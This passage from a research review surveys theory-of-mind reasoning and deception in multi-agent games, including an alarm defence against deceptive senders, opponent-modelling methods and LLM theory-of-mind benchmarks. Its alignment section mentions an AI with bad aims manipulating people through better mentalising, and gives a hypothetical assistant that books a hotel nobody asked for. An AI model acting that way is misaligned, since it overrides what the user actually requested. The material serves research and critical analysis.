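The table illustrates the threat with a rough calculation of a sender's total profit over 12 rounds, counting only the reward check. A sender that ignores the alarm offers 0.3 and then 0.1 until the receiver stops accepting. A careful sender pays just enough to keep the receiver's total inside the expected range, which takes about 4.6 units when ω is 0.1 and 5.4 when ω is 0.3.

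| Sender's threshold | Setting ω | Receiver has no alarm | Sender ignores the alarm | Sender avoids the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The sender with the low threshold has a lot to lose if the receiver walks away, and does best by paying the receiver. The sender with the high threshold makes little profit from fair offers. Under the stricter setting, it does just as well by taking what it can in two rounds and letting the receiver walk away.

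The receiver must also be certain to carry out the threat. Once the alarm has gone off, she would be better off accepting 0.1 than getting nothing, and a sender who expected her to give in would ignore the alarm. Committing to the policy in advance solves this. But no threat works in the last round, when there is nothing left to withhold, so even a careful sender can safely offer zero.

Agents that don't model the receiver can't foresee how she will respond. A random sender makes the same offers whether or not she threatens it. A threshold sender would raise its offers when she refused, but a receiver who has pulled the grim trigger would refuse the better offers too. The order-3 receiver who mistook a threshold sender for a random one, and so accepted tiny offers, would have this problem. With the reward check, she would probably notice that something was wrong, and her first few refusals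 would bring better offers, but she would never accept one.

### How much it helps

In the simulations, both order-2 senders still pose as random, but they have to do it more convincingly, by varying their offers instead of making only low ones. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's falls by more than 40 per cent. With δ and ω both at 0.3, the sender with the low threshold triggers the alarm after six rounds, and the ratio is still lower than without the defence.

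However, the receiver can be worse off even when the ratio is lower. In the sequence above, a receiver with no alarm would end up with 1.4 units and the sender with 10.6, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. If she stops accepting after two rounds, she has 0.4 and the sender has 1.6, a ratio of 4 to 1. She has reduced the ratio by 47 per cent but lost more than two thirds of her income.

Her own reward is therefore the better measure, and it gives mixed results. Alon and colleagues compare her reward with the 0.1 per round she gets when a sender exploits her, and test five values of each setting.

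| Sender | Receiver's average reward without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Order 2, threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | up to about 0.2; higher than 0.1 with most settings, but less than half as much with some |
| Order 2, threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | above 0.1 only with both settings at 0.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | about 0.4 with loose settings; much less with strict ones |

The best result against the first sender came when both settings were low. (The paper describes a low ω as strict in some places and lenient in others, but in its algorithm low values are lenient.) Against the second sender, the alarm usually ends the game early, which hurts both players. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence because the sender's reward also falls substantially. That loss could discourage such a sender from playing with the receiver at all, but in a single game she would have earned more by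 letting it exploit her.

The rough calculation above is too favourable to the defence. If the sender with the low threshold paid 4.6 units over 12 rounds, the receiver would average 0.38 per round, about twice her best result in the simulations. One reason for the gap is that even this sender eventually sets off the alarm, once the offers needed to avoid it no longer benefit the sender. Alon presents the framework as improving the defended agent's payoff, but whether it does depends on the settings and the opponent.

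### The cost of false alarms

A receiver without an alarm earns 0.5 per round from a truly random sender. The defence reduces this to about 0.4 even with the most lenient settings, because she sometimes mistakes the sender for a deceiver and stops accepting. The chance of at least one false alarm during the game is just under 50 per cent when both settings are 0.1, and close to 100 per cent when both are high.

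The rates are this high because the checks run in every round and the receiver never reconsiders a type she has ruled out. With ω at 0.1, the reward check alone rejects up to a fifth of random senders in a given round. With ω at 0.3, it rejects up to three fifths. Half of these rejections are of senders who have been unusually generous. Alon and colleagues mention that the agent could react only to low totals, which would clearly help a receiver who plays with random senders.

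With lenient settings, the receiver gains about 0.1 per round from the defence against a deceiver with a low threshold and loses about 0.1 per round against a random sender. The defence is worth using only if she meets such deceivers at least as often as random senders. An agent that mostly meets harmless partners would do better without the defence, or with a much less sensitive version.

### A game with nothing to share

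The defence has a smaller downside in the second game that Alon and colleagues simulate. In each of 12 rounds, one player picks a row of a payoff table and the other picks a column. The number where they meet is what the row player wins and the column player loses. There are two possible tables, and the same one applies in every round. The row player may know which one it is, but the column player never does.

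| Row player's choice | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Second table, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the first table applies and the row player knows it. At order 0, he assumes that the column player picks at random. The top row would then win him 2 on average and the bottom row only 0.67, so he plays top. An order-1 column player sees this, infers that the first table applies and plays the middle column, where nobody wins anything.

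An order-2 row player plays bottom to make the column player think that the second table applies. She chooses left, expecting to lose nothing, and loses 4. On average, he finishes 7 points ahead per round. An order-3 column player isn't fooled. She picks the right-hand column, where his bluff loses him 2 points a round. He has no hypothesis for an opponent who would do this on purpose, so he treats her choice as noise and keeps bluffing.

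The ℵ-IPOMDP ends this. Neither player sees payoffs until the end, so the row player can't use the reward check, but he can see that an order-1 column player would hardly ever choose the right-hand column. This sets off the alarm, and he switches to minimax. His worst result is 0 in the top row and −2 in the bottom row, so he plays top, which is also what an honest player would do. The column player's best reply is the middle column, and both get 0 from then on.

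This defence works without deterrence, because the top row guarantees the row player at least 0 whether or not his opponent foresees the switch. False alarms also do less harm than in the ultimatum game, because his fallback is a reasonable way to play anyway. But he can be sure of getting at least 0 only because he knows which table applies. A column player who used minimax would choose the right-hand column, where she could still lose 2 a round.

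### What the alarm cannot do

No combination of settings worked best against all three senders. The agent also can't find good settings by practising alone, because it can't measure how often it would miss a deceiver it can't simulate. Simulating the types it knows only shows how often they set off a false alarm. Alon and colleagues suggest that agents could learn the settings from experience.

Another problem is that a deceptive sender knows about the alarm. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The sender works out how far it can go without being caught and stops just short of that, so the alarm limits the deception but doesn't expose it. A receiver could make evasion harder by choosing the alarm's settings at random before each game, so that the sender would know only the odds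 of setting it off.

A deceiver who imitates another type perfectly will never set it off. That does no harm when every round is worth the same, because the victim gets what she expects, but it could do great harm when the stakes vary. For example, a trading partner could behave honestly in a hundred small deals and then cheat in a large one.

The agent can also mistake an innocent difference for an attack, because it treats every mismatch with its expectations as a sign of an opponent outside its hierarchy. The other agent may merely have unexpected preferences or be choosing more randomly than usual. An agent that is too sensitive to surprises would therefore look paranoid even without over-mentalising. This gives Alon and colleagues a second possible explanation of paranoia, alongside the excessive depth of reasoning in their earlier model.

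An agent may also refuse to cooperate when a partner shares more than the agent's model predicts. A more sensible agent might return the favour, although generosity can be a trick, as when the witch feeds Hansel and Gretel.

Several of these faults come from the all-or-nothing response. Alon and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no result with a degree of fit, which would let the agent react more mildly to small mismatches. Adding all the lower orders to the agent's hypotheses, as suggested earlier, would also keep it from mistaking a simple opponent for one that reasons more deeply. If the players can talk, a warning may be enough and would let an innocent partner explain. The agent could also deliberately probe a partner it suspects, as some computer security systems do with their users.

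*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) takes a more gradual approach to competitive games. The agent exploits what it has learned about an opponent, but only as far as a fixed limit on its possible losses allows. Suppose Omar has played rock 60 per cent of the time in rock-paper-scissors, and paper and scissors 20 per cent each. If Dana always played paper, she would win 0.4 a round on average if he carried on, but lose every round if he had been setting a trap. If she instead plays paper one time in ten and picks at random otherwise, she gains 0.04 a round on average if her model of him is right and loses at most 0.1 on average if it is wrong, even if she never detects the trap. The method only works in games small enough for the agent to calculate its worst case exactly.

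### Learning to respond to a deeper opponent

An agent could also respond to the alarm by trying to understand its opponent. In the ultimatum game, the order-1 receiver would need one more level of reasoning to model order-1 opponents and two more to model the order-2 sender. Each level multiplies the planning she has to do, whereas the alarm needs only 200 simulated sequences for each type of opponent she already models.

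Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, reduce the cost by having the agent learn its deeper models instead of planning with them from scratch. The agent first practises against many opponents. From this it learns what opponents usually do and how the environment responds to each move. When it meets a new opponent, it repeats four steps:

1. It adjusts its basic model to the opponent's real moves.
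2. It simulates the game to find the opponent's best response to its own policy, and trains a copy of the basic model on that response. The copy represents an opponent who reasons one level deeper.
3. It repeats the second step with the new model to add another level.
4. It averages the predictions of all the models, giving more weight to those that have recently predicted best.

Yu and colleagues tested this in two competitive games. In the triangle game, two players move between three landmarks, and the agent's best landmark depends on where its opponent is. In the football game, the agent is a goalkeeper facing a single shooter. Some opponents never changed their policy, some kept learning from their rewards, and some predicted the agent's next action and responded to it. The table compares the method with Meta-MAPG, the strongest rival method, which learns in advance how to adapt to learning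 opponents, and with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that doesn't model the opponent.

| Game and opponent | Yu and colleagues' method | Meta-MAPG | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle game, fixed | −1.2 | −2.0 | −13.3 |
| Triangle game, learning | −1.7 | −5.8 | −18.4 |
| Triangle game, predicting | −2.8 | −6.1 | −20.5 |
| Football, fixed | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Football, learning | 51% | 37% | 22% |
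| Football, predicting | 64% | 31% | 26% |

The triangle scores are negative because the rules favour the opponent, and the football figures are the share of games won. The extra levels helped mainly against opponents that changed or made predictions. Against fixed opponents, the basic model alone did about as well. Using two, three or four models gave similar results. Yu and colleagues prefer two or three because errors build up from one level to the next and each level adds computation.

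These results show that an agent can learn to cope with opponents who anticipate its moves, but they are weaker evidence about deception. An opponent who predicts the agent's next action and responds to it is reasoning at about order 1, whereas the sender who poses as random manipulates what the receiver believes. The agent also had 100 episodes to adapt to each opponent, while a deceived receiver has 12 rounds. In mixed-motive games, the method also assumes that the agent can see its opponents' rewards during practice, which would reveal the thresholds that senders and receivers keep private.

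The designer also fixes the number of levels of reasoning in advance. An alarm like the ℵ-IPOMDP's could prompt the agent to add a level when it needs one, and to retaliate only as a last resort. A clever opponent might still exploit this by behaving in ways that mislead the agent as it learns.

In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026), the agent does more of the work before the encounter. It trains a separate response to each level of opponent, then learns to choose among them as the game unfolds. This avoids most planning during play, but switching can leave a policy in a situation that never came up in its training. The agent may also lack the best response to an opponent of uncertain level, because that response may not be the best one against any single level.

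### Does deception lead to an arms race?

If one agent responds to deception by reasoning more deeply, the deceiver can do the same. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (Sarkadi, 2023) simulates this in a population of deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind. Successful strategies spread, and the two sides take turns dominating the population. Investigators have to reason one level deeper than the deceivers to win. Sarkadi concludes that agents can use theory of mind both to deceive and to defend themselves against deception.

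Sarkadi also co-wrote the ℵ-IPOMDP paper, which offers the alarm as a less demanding way to resist manipulation than joining the race to reason more deeply. Alon goes further and argues, from the case of the over-mentalising receiver, that deeper reasoning can backfire. A population of investigators who kept adding levels would get better at catching sophisticated deceivers and worse at dealing with everyone else. How far the race goes should therefore depend on how common such deceivers are.

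Selection doesn't always favour deeper reasoning, even when no opponent punishes excess depth. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) simulates the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or let it continue for higher stakes. Players with limited depth flourished as long as they sometimes made reasoning mistakes and could hope for larger gains later. They also evolved a bias towards optimism, and their behaviour was close to people's average behaviour in experiments. But both players can gain by letting the game continue, so the result is weaker evidence about encounters in which one side profits only by deceiving the other.

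The alarm might not end the arms race between sender and receiver either. The order-2 sender already simulates the receiver's checks to find out what it can get away with, so if the receiver improves her checks, the sender has a reason to improve its imitation. Alon and colleagues expect the defence to work similarly against deceivers that reason even more deeply, but they have not tested this.

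## Do language models adjust how deeply they reason about others?

The agents in the simulations above reason at an order a designer set, or choose from a few orders a designer supplied. A language model has no such setting, so researchers have to judge from its moves and answers whether it is modelling another mind, how deeply, and whether the depth changes with the opponent. The strongest sign that the depth can change comes from GPT-5, released in August 2025, which adapted to its opponents in rock-paper-scissors better than people did.

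### Playing against opponents of hidden depth

Sohail and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 2.0 Flash between August and October 2025, and compared them with 251 people. In their first task, the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking otherwise. The employer is a program that tracks the employee's choices and takes into account that the employee may be tracking the employer's choices too.

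The reported averages fit a payoff of 50 for each right choice and nothing for each wrong one, so an employee who tossed a coin every round would average 25. In some runs, the researchers asked the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own. They left this prompt out for GPT-5 because it reasons before answering without being asked.

| Player | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, asked to predict first |
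|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | – |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in at least 95 per cent of rounds, which made them easy to catch. When asked to predict what the employer would do, they no longer shirked so consistently. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so these two models probably gained mainly by becoming less predictable. Of these three models, only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. Even people and GPT-5 did only slightly better than chance.

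Sohail and colleagues also looked at which type of reasoning best explained each group's choices. Order-2 reasoning, in which the employee considers how her own choices shape what the employer expects, was the best fit for people, GPT-5 and the prompted versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Such a fit doesn't prove good reasoning, since the prompted Gemini was wrong more often than right.

The second task, rock-paper-scissors, tests adaptation more directly. It follows Buergi and colleagues' human experiments, with each opponent staying at order 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds. For the models, the researchers replaced the three moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models tend to favour certain moves under their usual names.

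To measure adaptation, the researchers used CHASE, the model from those experiments, to estimate what each player believed about the opponent's order in each round. They excluded the 45 per cent of rounds in which no order had a probability above a half. They then tested whether players reasoned one order above the opponent more often than at any other order.

| Player | Change in points per round for each extra order of the opponent | One order above an order-0 opponent? | Above order 1? | Above order 2? |
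|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.06 | yes | yes | yes |
| People | −0.03 | yes | partly | no |
| DeepSeek | −0.23 | yes | partly | no |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict first | −0.12 | not analysed | not analysed | not analysed |

GPT-5 outscored the other groups against every opponent, and it was the only one that did better as opponents reasoned more deeply. By the end of a block, its estimated beliefs about the opponent's order were also more accurate than people's, and the gap was widest against order 2. The prompt that had helped DeepSeek in the inspection game did not raise its overall score here. With the prompt, DeepSeek's moves resembled those of a player who only responds to the opponent's most frequent choices.

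The comparison with people was uneven because GPT-5 could see the results of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. The confidence rule of de Weerd and colleagues fitted GPT-5's moves better than CHASE did, once the comparison penalised CHASE for its extra parameters. Both models describe a player who adapts, but they define order 0 differently, so it is less certain which order GPT-5 used than that it adjusted. The share of rounds in which a player reasoned at the right order was only weakly related to its score, and none of the correlations was significant.

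Matching the opponent's order is only part of adaptive mentalising. The researchers fixed GPT-5's reasoning effort at medium, so the study cannot show whether the model would reason less about an opponent who requires less reasoning. Each model faced only one opponent per run, so none had to notice a change of opponent partway through.

### Ten orders deep, when somebody supplies the depth

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They used the five-player ring game and three others in which each order of reasoning has its own move. In their version of the 11–20 game, players name a number from 50 to 70 and earn the largest bonus for naming exactly 2 less than the opponent. Order 0 names 70, order 1 names 68, and so on down to 50 at order 10. A model that repeated the usual answer of undercutting by one would get this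 wrong.

In one condition, the researchers described the opponent's level of reasoning to the model. In the other, the model had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's earlier moves, which it could look up. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right move.

| Game | Sonnet 4.6, level described | Other three models, level described | All four models, level inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
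| 11–20, modified | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand (dividing 20 units) | 49% | 84–88% | 1–3% |
| Five-player ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

When they knew the opponent's level, most of these models could carry out ten steps of nested reasoning, far more than people usually manage. Sonnet scored lower mostly because it consistently stopped one step short beyond order 4, although each step it took was correct. The descriptions also changed from ordinary language to numbered levels at about that point, so Sonnet may have counted the levels from a different starting point, a confusion that also affects papers in this field.

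Inferring the opponent's level was much harder, partly because the opponents made random errors. By Zhang and Sarkar's formula for these errors, an order-1 opponent makes the move that fits its order about 96 per cent of the time in the 11–20 game, 84 per cent in the ring game and only 41 per cent in the Nash demand game, where a slightly lower claim yields almost the same payoff. The models were also most accurate in the 11–20 game and least accurate in the Nash demand game. Thirty moves are still enough to identify the opponent's level, so the models did fail, but perhaps more at statistics than at mentalising.

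The models usually succeeded in the 11–20 game, and their errors came at the two ends of the range of opponents. Against an order-0 opponent, they identified its move correctly but then reasoned several steps too far. At the other end, the right answer was 50, but they answered 70 in 64 of 80 trials, even though they had identified the opponent almost exactly in their written reasoning.

All four models were more accurate in trials where their written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. Sonnet's accuracy was 40 per cent in these trials and 19 per cent in the others, while Gemma's was 21 per cent and 16 per cent respectively. Sonnet mentioned this in 6 per cent of trials, compared with 66 per cent for DeepSeek. Considering the opponent's thinking may have improved accuracy, or the models may have considered it more often when the opponent's moves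 were easier to interpret.

### Guessing against people, other AIs and copies

A model can also adjust to a description of its opponent, without seeing any of the opponent's moves. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play "guess two thirds of the average". The prompts described the other players as humans, as "other AI models" or as "AI models like you", and each model answered each prompt 50 times.

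Twenty-one of the models guessed lower against AIs than against people. Their median guess was 20 against people and 0 against both other AIs and "models like you". Twelve of them, including o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically guessed 0 against AIs. Guesses against the two kinds of AI differed by only about 1 point on average.

A guess of 20 is sensible against people, whose average guess usually puts the winning number between about 13 and 23. If all 28 models had played one another, their average guess would have been roughly 9 and the winning number about 6, so a guess of 0 is less sensible against this group of AIs. The models that guessed 0 overestimated how deeply their peers would reason, a mild case of over-mentalising.

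Kim interprets the differences as self-awareness and concludes that the models consider themselves more rational than others. But a model could give the same answers without considering its own reasoning. It could have learned from its training data that people guess about 20 in this famous game and that perfectly logical players guess 0, and then associated AIs with logic.

Some models did not adjust to their opponents. Whoever they were playing, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50, Claude 3 Haiku guessed 33 and Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed 22. These are almost exactly the guesses of orders 0, 1 and 2. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, early chatbots that are now outdated, also guessed 50 in a three-player version of the game.

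In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that language models retrieve a fixed depth of reasoning for each category of game. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models, released in 2024, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. Every token a player puts into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so contributing benefits the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then gradually give less. Contributions from models of every size stayed flat or rose.

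The models contributed more when the game had no definite end than when it had a fixed number of rounds. But when Teo told them which round was the last, they did not contribute less in it, even though nobody could respond afterwards.

This may no longer be true of stronger models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, which ran 25 models through 38 games and found that they did stop cooperating in the last round. GPT-5's results in rock-paper-scissors are also hard to explain if its depth of reasoning is fixed. But stopping in the last round is a textbook strategy, so a model could retrieve that too.

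### Tests that give away the depth

Most tests of theory of mind in language models use stories and questions instead of games. Wagner and colleagues argue that these tests leave out half of the task. An agent first has to decide whether to mentalise and how deeply, then draw the right conclusion at that depth. In their notation, it chooses a depth k for a problem X, then works out the answer Y from P(Y | do(k), X). The "do" means that the agent sets k itself.

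A language model can go wrong in three ways: by mentalising when it doesn't need to, by reasoning too shallowly, or by choosing the right depth and then making a mistake. The usual tests mainly detect the third error because the wording of the question gives away the depth. In one of the paper's examples, "What does John think that Mary thinks about what day it is?", the two uses of "think" show that the question involves two minds. When Dana meets Omar on the narrow road, she has to work out for herself how many minds to consider.

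Wagner and colleagues wanted to show how much a question's wording reveals about the order of reasoning it requires. They took 100 questions from each of two difficult benchmarks, HiToM and FANToM, and asked models to name the order each question required without answering it.

| Model | HiToM, order named correctly | FANToM, order named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43–45% | 52–53% |
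| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 92–100% | 86–92% |

The higher figures are for answers with step-by-step reasoning. The models scored the same whether or not they saw the story, so they needed only the question. Answering the questions was harder, and GPT-4 had got only 59 per cent of HiToM right in an earlier test. These models are old, but the experiment is better evidence about the benchmarks than about the models, and newer models take similar tests.

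A high score on such a benchmark therefore shows that a model can follow nested beliefs when the question makes clear that it has to. It doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted, or refrain when there was no need. If a question can be answered without mentalising, a right answer doesn't show whether the model mentalised. A wrong answer could come from too little depth or from poor logic. Wagner and colleagues recommend interactive tests in which the model is a participant, with partners who reason at different depths and both cooperative and competitive situations.

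### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, have improved greatly at mathematics and programming. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether extended reasoning also helps with theory of mind. They compared models with and without it on HiToM, whose stories involve up to four nested beliefs and characters who lie, and on two benchmarks with less nesting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and then with extended reasoning.

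| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

Reasoning improved scores on ToMBench, slightly lowered them on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. More reasoning could also lower scores, as on HiToM, where o3 scored 83.8 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 69.3 per cent at its highest. Forcing Qwen3-8B to stop after 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) raised its score from 48.1 to 70.6 per cent, and removing the multiple-choice options raised DeepSeek-R1's from 54.9 to 69.1 per cent. Gong and colleagues conclude that the models reason their way from correct answers to wrong ones, and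 look for reasons to pick an option instead of working out the solution.

A limit on answer length may explain part of this. Gong and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at that same length, so many of them could be answers that were cut off before the model reached a conclusion. That would explain why an early stop helps, since it makes the model answer before it reaches the limit, and why shorter questions without options also help. The decline in o3 could have the same cause if the limit also applied to its hidden reasoning. A rerun with a much higher limit would show whether this explanation is right.

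The case for adjusting effort to the question is stronger. On the deepest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly both with and without reasoning, 49 only with it and 39 only without it. A perfect rule for choosing when to reason would have got 146 right, compared with 107 for always reasoning and 97 for never reasoning. Gong and colleagues tried a simple rule that ends the reasoning once the word "wait" has appeared too often. It raised one model's score on HiToM from 57.1 to 70.1 per cent but made little difference on the easier benchmarks.

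de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave classic psychological tests to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. The models' answers were almost perfect, even on stories about sarcasm and double bluffs, so these tests can no longer tell current models apart. The researchers then wrote 14 new questions based on small changes to familiar stories, of the sort that had defeated GPT-3. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning switched on and 7 with it off. In one case, without reasoning, it claimed that a man who had just filled a shoe box with toys would believe the label he had put on it himself. It corrected this when asked why.

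De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, but doesn't give it a new kind of theory of mind. This view is compatible with Gong and colleagues' results, because a model is less likely to lose track of a short story about one mistaken person than of one with four nested beliefs and a character who lies.

Nearly every model still failed the same four of the 14 questions, with or without reasoning. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower seems to be in plain view, so Adu would see it on returning to the room. In its reasoning, Claude classified the story as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. It carried out the second of Wagner and colleagues' two steps competently but got the first wrong, because it attributed a false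 belief to someone who could see where the flower was. GPT-5 at high effort made the same mistake.

### One move, several explanations

If a model guesses 22 in the guessing game, we can't tell from the guess alone whether it reasoned at order 2, remembered that 22 is a good answer, or learned that numbers in the low twenties tend to win.

The same problem arises with people, such as the player who stepped aside in the narrow corridor, and with much simpler programs. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes a program that learned to negotiate in Colored Trails from records of human games. Using only statistics, it did about as well as agents with up to second-order theory of mind. Language models are trained on far more data about human behaviour than that program was, so good play is weaker evidence of mentalising in a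 language model than in an agent that starts with no such data.

Researchers can rule out some explanations by changing the task, but each design leaves others open.

| Design | What it separates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A different right move for each order (Zhang and Sarkar) | One order from another | Whether the model reasoned or continued a number pattern |
| Changed payoffs or disguised wording | Recalling an answer from working one out | Whether the working involved another mind |
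| An opponent of hidden order, over many rounds (Sohail and colleagues) | A fixed depth from one that follows the opponent | Whether the model tracked the opponent's thinking or only its moves |
| The same game with different opponents described (Kim) | A fixed answer from one that depends on who is playing | Whether the model reasoned or relied on a stereotype |
| Stories in which the usual false-belief answer is wrong (de Haan and colleagues) | Mentalising out of habit from mentalising when necessary | How deeply the model can reason |

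Recall of familiar games affects how models play. Zhang and Sarkar cite a 2026 study in which models did much worse when randomly generated payoffs replaced well-known games, and another in which models kept playing the standard strategy after the payoffs changed and made it wrong. To limit such effects, *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) reworded the guessing game so that models would be less likely to recognise it.

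The ring game has two of these safeguards. It is new, and its right answers rise and fall as the order increases, so a model can't find them by subtracting the same number each time. Three of the four models still usually answered correctly when they had the opponent's level, which is good evidence that they worked through the steps. But once a model has the level, the steps are arithmetic, and it could do them without treating the neighbours as agents with beliefs.

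The main alternative explanation for GPT-5's success is that it spotted patterns in its opponents' moves. A control that Devaine and colleagues used with people would help test this. GPT-5 would face the same opponents described once as players and once as slot machines. If it adapted equally well under both descriptions, its success would be little evidence of mentalising. If it adapted only when the opponents were described as players, the belief that it faced another mind must have contributed.

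A model's written reasoning is also evidence, though imperfect. In Zhang and Sarkar's games, the depth of reasoning the models described closely matched the depth of their moves when they knew the opponent's level, but the match broke down when they had to infer the level from very noisy histories. Other research has found that models often act on information their explanations never mention, so Zhang and Sarkar claim only that the written reasoning was consistent with the moves, not that it caused them.

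Researchers can study a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. A survey by Hieu Minh Nguyen in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), a collection of workshop papers, describes studies in which simple classifiers trained on language models' internal activity could identify what a character in a story believed. Shifting the activity along the directions found by the classifiers also changed the models' answers to false-belief questions, which suggests that the models use this information. Similar work on a model in the middle of a game could show whether it represents the opponent's order of reasoning and revises it after a surprising move. Researchers outside OpenAI can't do this with GPT-5 because they have no access to its internal activity.

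## What could this do for the alignment of AI with people?

An AI system is aligned with people if it does what they want, or what they would want on reflection. It can fail because it misunderstands them, or because it understands them but pursues something else. Better mentalising could reduce the misunderstandings, but it could also make a system with bad aims more dangerous, because people are easier to manipulate if you know what they think.

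### One question, read at three orders

Suppose Dana is at dinner and asks the assistant on her phone, "When is the last train to Leeds?" The train leaves at 22:50. Her calendar shows the dinner ends at 22:45, and the station is 20 minutes away.

| Order | How the assistant reads the question | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is a request for a line from the timetable | Answers "22:50" |
| 1 | Dana wants to go to Leeds tonight and hasn't noticed that she will miss the train | Answers "22:50" and adds that she should leave by 22:30 |
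| 2 | Dana knows that the assistant does what she tells it, so she would have asked for a ticket if she wanted to travel. She must be hinting that she would rather stay | Books her a hotel |

If Dana just wants to get home, she misses her train because the order-0 assistant reads too little into what she says, or pays for a room she doesn't want because the order-2 assistant reads too much into it. But a deeper reading is sometimes right. If Dana asked only for the time because she hadn't decided whether to go, an order-1 assistant might buy her a ticket, while an order-2 assistant would notice that she hadn't asked for one.

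The assistant's conclusion depends heavily on how it thinks Dana chose her words. Suppose one in ten people in her position would like a hotel. If people ask about the train equally often whether they want to travel or stay, her question reveals nothing, and the probability that she wants a hotel is still 10 per cent. Now suppose the assistant assumes that nine in ten travellers would have asked for a ticket, and that nine in ten of those who want to stay would have asked only for the time. The probability becomes

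(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

All of the extra 40 points come from the assumption. An assistant unsure which order applied could ask Dana whether she wants a room, and she could answer in a few seconds.

### Is the person teaching or just acting?

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring goals from behaviour. The program calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be under each of many possible goals, then applies Bayes' rule. It usually assumes that people pursue their goals directly, with some noise. But people act differently when they know that someone is learning from them.

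Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot gets this wrong. They distinguish four agents, which fit the scale of orders used here:

- the literal human (order 0) simply pursues her goal
- the literal robot (order 1) assumes that it is watching a literal human
- the pedagogic human (order 2) chooses actions that will teach a literal robot her goal
- the pedagogic robot (order 3) assumes that it is watching a pedagogic human.

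In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass, and considers both answers equally likely. If the grass is allowed, a literal human walks on the grass half the time and on the pavement otherwise. A pedagogic human always walks on the grass, to show the robot that this is allowed.

The robot now sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that the grass is allowed from a half to a third. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass. If the person was teaching, the literal robot updates in the right direction but is less sure than it could be. If she was only out for a walk, the pedagogic robot is certain of something she never meant to tell it. It has no reason to ask her, and if she crosses the grass the next day, none of its hypotheses can explain why.

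Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds whenever the human and the robot share the same payoff, U:

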